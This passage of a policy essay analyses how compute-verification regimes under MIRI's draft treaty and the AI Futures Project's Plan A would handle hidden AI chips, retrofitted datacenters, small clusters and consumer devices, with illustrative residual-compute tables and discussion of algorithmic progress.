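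Devices already in use would be the hardest case. Once new chips were bad at training AI models, old ones would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to train a model in secret. Governments would then have a reason to record resales and question people who collected old gaming cards. Because such rules would apply to owners, Alexander's reply holds only if governments are willing to leave old devices alone until they wear out.

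He comes close to admitting this in his introduction to Plan A on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that governments can slow the progress that will eventually make dangerous training possible on academic hardware, but that stopping it completely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A's solution is to finish its work before that training becomes possible. His defense is therefore much more convincing for a temporary regime than for MIRI's treaty, which might have to last several decades.

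### What datacenter oversight would miss

Chip registries, network taps and bandwidth caps apply to AI chips at known sites, so they would not cover a training run on home computers. *Import AI 398* (2025), a newsletter issue about distributed training, predicts that distant computers will exchange updates "below the waterline" of many proposed monitoring systems. It quotes researchers who hope that loosely connected groups of small models will be trained on many kinds of device around the world.

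Electricity use would reveal little about what consumer devices are doing. A million devices drawing 100 watts each would use 100 megawatts, as much as a large datacenter, but each household would add only about as much as a television. Counting the chips produced wouldn't help either, because it shows how many exist but not how they are used.

A project of that size would still be hard to hide. Even for a run at MIRI's limit, the organizers would have to install software on about a million machines. Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, security companies look for programs that run without permission, and volunteers talk. Marketplace operators could notice one customer renting thousands of cards, and whistleblowers could expose a warehouse of gaming cards as easily as a hidden datacenter. Datacenter checks would also limit use of the finished model, because operators of monitored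 sites would refuse to run it and home computers could run only a limited number of copies.

Someone improving an existing model at home would show none of these signs. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion worries that people could use the research published under Plan A to make current open-weight models dangerous. This might take only one computer, with no bulk purchase or recruits. Another participant would therefore restrict the publication of AI research, much as the United States has restricted sensitive radar technology. One of the plan's authors is open to the idea if there is enough political will, but warns that restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

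## How should effort be divided among the tiers under uncertainty?

A government with a limited number of inspectors and engineers can use them to strengthen retrofits, find hidden chips, check small clusters or oversee consumer hardware. These tasks are comparable because compute that escapes the rules in any tier could go toward the same forbidden training run. The total left for such training is:

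**residual compute = the sum, over all tiers, of stock × share usable undetected × usefulness per unit**

The stock is measured in H100-equivalents. The share usable undetected is the fraction of the stock that a violator could use for forbidden training before anyone noticed. Usefulness is measured relative to an unrestricted AI chip in an ordinary datacenter. It is 1 for a chip in a hidden datacenter and 0.001 for a chip in a datacenter whose retrofit slows training 1,000-fold.

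### An illustrative sum

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.5% are hidden, 1% are in small clusters whose owners file reports, and the rest are in retrofitted datacenters. Owners could divert a tenth of the small clusters unnoticed, but training across distant sites would halve the diverted clusters' efficiency. These figures only illustrate the method.

| Tier | Stock | Share usable undetected | Usefulness | Residual compute |
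|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted datacenters | 19,500,000 | 100% | 0.001 | 19,500 |
| Hidden AI chips | 300,000 | 100% | 1 | 300,000 |
| Small reported clusters | 200,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 10,000 |

Hidden chips make up 91% of the total. A retrofit ten times as strong would remove another 17,550 H100-equivalents, but inspectors could achieve the same by finding 6% of the hidden chips.

The best division of effort depends on how much the retrofit slows training. Retrofitted datacenters and hidden chips contribute equally to the remaining compute when the slowdown is 65-fold, and hidden chips matter more beyond that point. If only 0.1% of chips were hidden, the slowdown would have to reach nearly 1,000-fold first. If low-communication training under a bandwidth cap is only ten times slower than normal, retrofitted datacenters still provide 1.95 million H100-equivalents, more than six times the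 hidden stock. The retrofit therefore has to slow training by well over tenfold before finding hidden chips becomes the better use of effort.

The sum overstates the compute any one violator could use, because a government's hidden chips and a foreign university's cluster will rarely serve the same project. Officials should estimate that amount separately for each plausible violator.

Even the smaller terms are large by the standards of MIRI's draft treaty. At half their peak speed, 300,000 H100s could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute of a frontier training run, in 39 days, and 20,000 could do it in 19 months. The 20,000 would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. To stretch that to a year, a regime would have to limit each violator to about 64 H100-equivalents, and no verification proposal comes close to doing so. The treaty's limit is therefore more credible as a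 legal rule with a safety margin than as a way to physically prevent training above it.

Researchers have paid less attention to hidden chips than the example would justify. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found 15 kinds for keeping monitored facilities within the rules, but only eight for finding hidden facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to determine whether verification succeeds, but they don't conclude that research should concentrate on it, because progress there may be harder. A sensible budget depends on both the size of a term, which shows how much there is to gain, and how much each extra inspector or engineer can reduce it.

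### When would consumer hardware dominate?

Under the rough assumptions used earlier for Plan A's estimate, the world's phones and computers are together about as fast as 10 million H100s. Suppose a violator could secretly enlist 1% of them. This is generous, since 1% is 65 million devices, over 30 times as many as Folding@home had.

The table compares devices that achieve 1%, 10% and 50% of their theoretical speed with AI chips that achieve 50%.

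| Usefulness of a consumer device | Residual compute from 1% of devices | Share of devices needed to match 300,000 hidden AI chips | Share needed to match 20,000 hidden AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.02) | 2,000 | More than exist | 10% |
| Middle (0.2) | 20,000 | 15% | 1% |
| High (1) | 100,000 | 3% | 0.2% |

If 300,000 AI chips were hidden, household devices could not secretly supply most of the hidden computing power, because that would take nearly 200 million devices even under the high estimate of their usefulness. They could supply most of it if inspectors had found all but 0.1% of AI chips and the devices turned out to be highly useful. Consumer hardware therefore matters more as the rest of the regime improves.

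If the three cases are equally likely, the average is about 41,000 H100-equivalents, and the high case accounts for over four-fifths of it. A planner who used only the middle case would underestimate the risk by half.

A million RTX 5090 gaming cards stockpiled in one datacenter would match more than two-thirds of the hidden stock in the example. Watching for bulk purchases is therefore likely to reduce residual compute more than any measure aimed at households.

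### How many chips could stay hidden?

Plan A's published figures for hidden compute differ by more than a factor of ten. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could locate 98.5% of chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Plan A's median estimate for a competent Chinese covert project is 0.5% of the world's compute. Its optimistic figure for all unmonitored compute is 0.1%, the low end of an 80% confidence interval.

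The scenario assumes a covert project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029, according to an author's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The project would therefore hold 0.25% of the world's stock. A hidden share of 0.1% would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, and 1.5% would be 3 million.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the percentages refer to different totals. Alexander applies 98.5% to all existing chips in one passage and to China's chips in another. If China held 8% of the world's compute before the deal, the other 1.5% of its stock would be 0.12% of the world's. Hidden chips may also belong to several owners who don't cooperate.

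Outside evidence supports a larger number. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips might stay unaccounted for, which is 5% of the current stock, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China alone is 3%. Neither figure measures what governments could find with full legal powers. But Barnett points out that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and might refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites.

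Physical searches are unlikely to close the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, but are much worse at finding smaller ones. They can't rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. The 10,000 threshold rests on this single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

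Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for datacenters. They note that chips keep doing more work per watt, so electricity use reveals less each year. Baker and colleagues would also use records from companies that supply other specialized datacenter equipment. If governments track all new production, they need to search for old chips only once, when the agreement begins.

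In Plan A, companies are about a year from superintelligence when the deal takes effect in 2030. One reader calculated that the scenario's covert project would still need until about 2044, and asked why it would take more than ten years to finish one year's work even though companies had to publish their algorithms. The author answered that compute drives much of the progress and the project would have very little compute. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, which is 200 times the compute the covert project had.

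A rough check suggests that the answer is plausible but sensitive to its assumptions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. By that rule, with 1/200 of the compute, one year's work would take about 40 years. The scenario's figure of 14 years therefore already assumes a lot of help from published research and other advances, and more help could shorten it further.

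Other participants thought the danger was overstated. One doubted that either government would attempt a covert project if both feared AI enough to sign such a deal, and noted that chips probably wear out after about five years of use. Another replied that each country could still gain power by cheating. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at about 20%. Plan A estimates a chance of about 50% that the deal will break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years.

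### What better algorithms do to the sum

Algorithmic progress makes every unmonitored chip more useful. Suppose a fifth of the hidden chips fail every year and their owner can't replace them. After five years only a third remain. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest published rate, each remaining chip can do as much as 243 could at the start, so the hidden stock as a whole is 80 times as powerful.

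Progress also changes which tiers matter. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, only the hidden chips in the example are enough. If that requirement falls to a third each year, the leftover capacity in retrofitted datacenters is enough after 18 months, and so are consumer devices in the middle case. Small clusters are enough about seven months later. A government can concentrate on the largest source at first, but after about two years it has to control all of them.

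The next table shows how long the requirement would take to fall from 100,000 to the size of a single cluster or card. The slowest rate, 1.2 times a year, represents strict limits on research, and the other two are the ends of the published range.

| Hardware that would be enough | At 1.2 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, where satellites start to miss sites | 13 years | 2 years | 7 months |
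| 16 H100-equivalents, the MIRI draft's lower line | 48 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| One RTX 5090 | 72 years | 12 years | 3 years |

The starting point is a guess, and the calculation ignores memory limits, which may keep large models off a single card for longer. The historical rates may also be too high for small clusters, since one participant in the Plan A discussion estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. The dates depend far more on the rate than on the starting point. If the project needed a million chips instead of 100,000, each date in the middle column would be only about two years later.

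### Slower research, a deadline or less compute

MIRI proposes restricting AI research, and Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Few people can advance frontier AI research, so officials could interview them regularly and would probably notice if many joined a secret program. This monitoring would become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

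Barnett also considers which failures governments could reverse. They could probably recover if someone subverted the monitoring in a datacenter, but recovering from the spread of untracked chips would be difficult, and undoing the discovery of better algorithms would be almost impossible. This is a reason to act on chips and research before perfecting the retrofit, even where the retrofit has more weight in the present sum.

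Critics doubt that restrictions would slow research enough. One commenter on Plan A imagines a small regulator with too many complaints to handle, which learns of a new training technique only after several companies have copied it. The commenter expects officials to slow progress by no more than half, and is more confident that they can control physical machines. Halving the pace would still be valuable because it would double every period in the table.

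Plan A would slow research too, but aims to finish its safety work before the limits fail. It favors gaining capability from more compute over better algorithms, because governments can guard chips but a covert project can copy ideas. One author estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all progress if companies published all their research, compared with 7% under strict secrecy.

The preference for more compute would require stronger restrictions on the top tier. If the stock grew a hundredfold, from 200 million to 20 billion H100-equivalents, a retrofit that slowed training 1,000-fold would still leave the training capacity of 20 million, 40 times what the scenario's covert project has. Reducing it to the covert project's 500,000 would take a 40,000-fold slowdown. But the hidden stock would not grow if governments tracked all new production. Under Plan A, effort would therefore have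 to move back from finding chips to checking large datacenters.

Forethought, a research organization, objects that growing compute also makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. By its reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. With a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would take a year without the added compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

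Plan A's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build almost all its datacenters in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's datacenters. Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. The side that retaliated would also lose its own datacenters. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the economy.

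The strength of the objection depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Forethought acknowledges that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly be fatal at any speed, a faster one adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, building more compute could make matters much worse. Supporters of Plan A can also argue that researchers would learn how to make AI safe in the years before the deal broke down, and that this might matter more than speed.

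Forethought leans toward limiting compute first and letting capabilities advance slowly through software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but destroying datacenters that people depended on would be much harder. Forethought admits that larger models may be easier to make safe and that better software is likely to leak to covert projects. One participant in the Plan A discussion supports a similar approach and thinks tight limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

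More compute increases the risk that remains in monitored datacenters, whereas better software makes hidden chips and consumer devices more dangerous, so the two need different kinds of oversight. A government that froze the supply of AI chips but let algorithms improve would have to spend more on finding old chips and prepare earlier for risks from consumer hardware.

### Should governments act early on consumer chips?

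Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone until production was on track to double. The alternative is to act before anyone knows whether it is necessary. Acting early can take several forms, some of which cost far less than others. The cost entries below are judgments, because nobody has published estimates.

| Measure | Cost if it proves unnecessary | Could governments reverse it? | Time until it has much effect |
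|---|---|---|---|
| Count consumer chips at the factory | Low | Yes | Short, if inspectors are already there |
| Develop a chip that trains AI slowly | Engineering and test production | Yes | About four years |
| Require that design in new devices | Loss of some lawful uses, possibly higher prices | Only for later devices | About five more years |
| Cap sales | Higher prices for every buyer | Yes, for later sales | Gradual, since old devices remain |

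Consumer hardware has the longest lead time in the regime. A redesign would take about nine years to reach most devices, compared with one year for the network limits in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

As a rough test of whether to wait, suppose again that a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that governments aim to replace most devices before one gaming card is enough. If the requirement falls by less than a factor of two a year, they could wait for a trigger in 2035 and still finish in time. If it falls by more than a factor of 4.3 a year, even a redesign that began now would be too late. Starting now rather than in 2035 therefore affects whether they finish in time only if the rate is between those two.

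The lowest published estimate, a factor of three, falls in that range, but most of the published range lies above it. If the higher estimates are right, only slower research would leave enough time for a redesign. A redesign would also do little about people who run finished models, because it would limit only training.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are, and governments may recognize one only after passing it. Most of the paper's recommendations concern AI chips. One is that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing in large datacenters instead, which would shrink the middle tier before any treaty existed.

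One of Plan A's authors warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run can exhaust political support and leave the world worse prepared than before. That risk seems high for a sudden cap on laptops and phones, but low for a research program on chip design. Governments could pay for the designs and count production now, and wait for better evidence before setting any requirements for new devices.

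### Which measurements would change the plan?

The most valuable measurement is probably a test of the retrofit on a real cluster with many racks, against the best low-communication training methods. In the example, the difference between a tenfold and a 1,000-fold slowdown is 1.93 million H100-equivalents, more than all the other terms combined. A government could use the result to decide whether to hire more engineers to work on bandwidth caps or more inspectors to look for chips.

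A trial inventory comes next. Estimates of the share of chips that are hidden range from 0.1% to 5%, which is between 20,000 and a million of today's chips. One country could compare several years of sales records with a physical count at a random sample of sites to estimate how many chips it can't account for. Scher and colleagues consider it a significant challenge to assure each side that the other has no secret project, so a count by foreign inspectors would be more informative than a domestic one.

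Tests of pooled household devices would matter less for now, because the three cases in the example differ by at most 98,000 H100-equivalents. But these tests are among the cheapest to run, and they would become more useful as inspectors found more of the hidden AI chips.

Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress would show how long any of these answers will stay valid. The most useful figure would be the rate on small clusters and single cards, which may be much lower than the rate at the frontier. AI companies have the best data on this, and governments could require them to report it. The size of the smallest dangerous training run is harder to establish, because researchers don't know how to predict a model's capabilities before training it.
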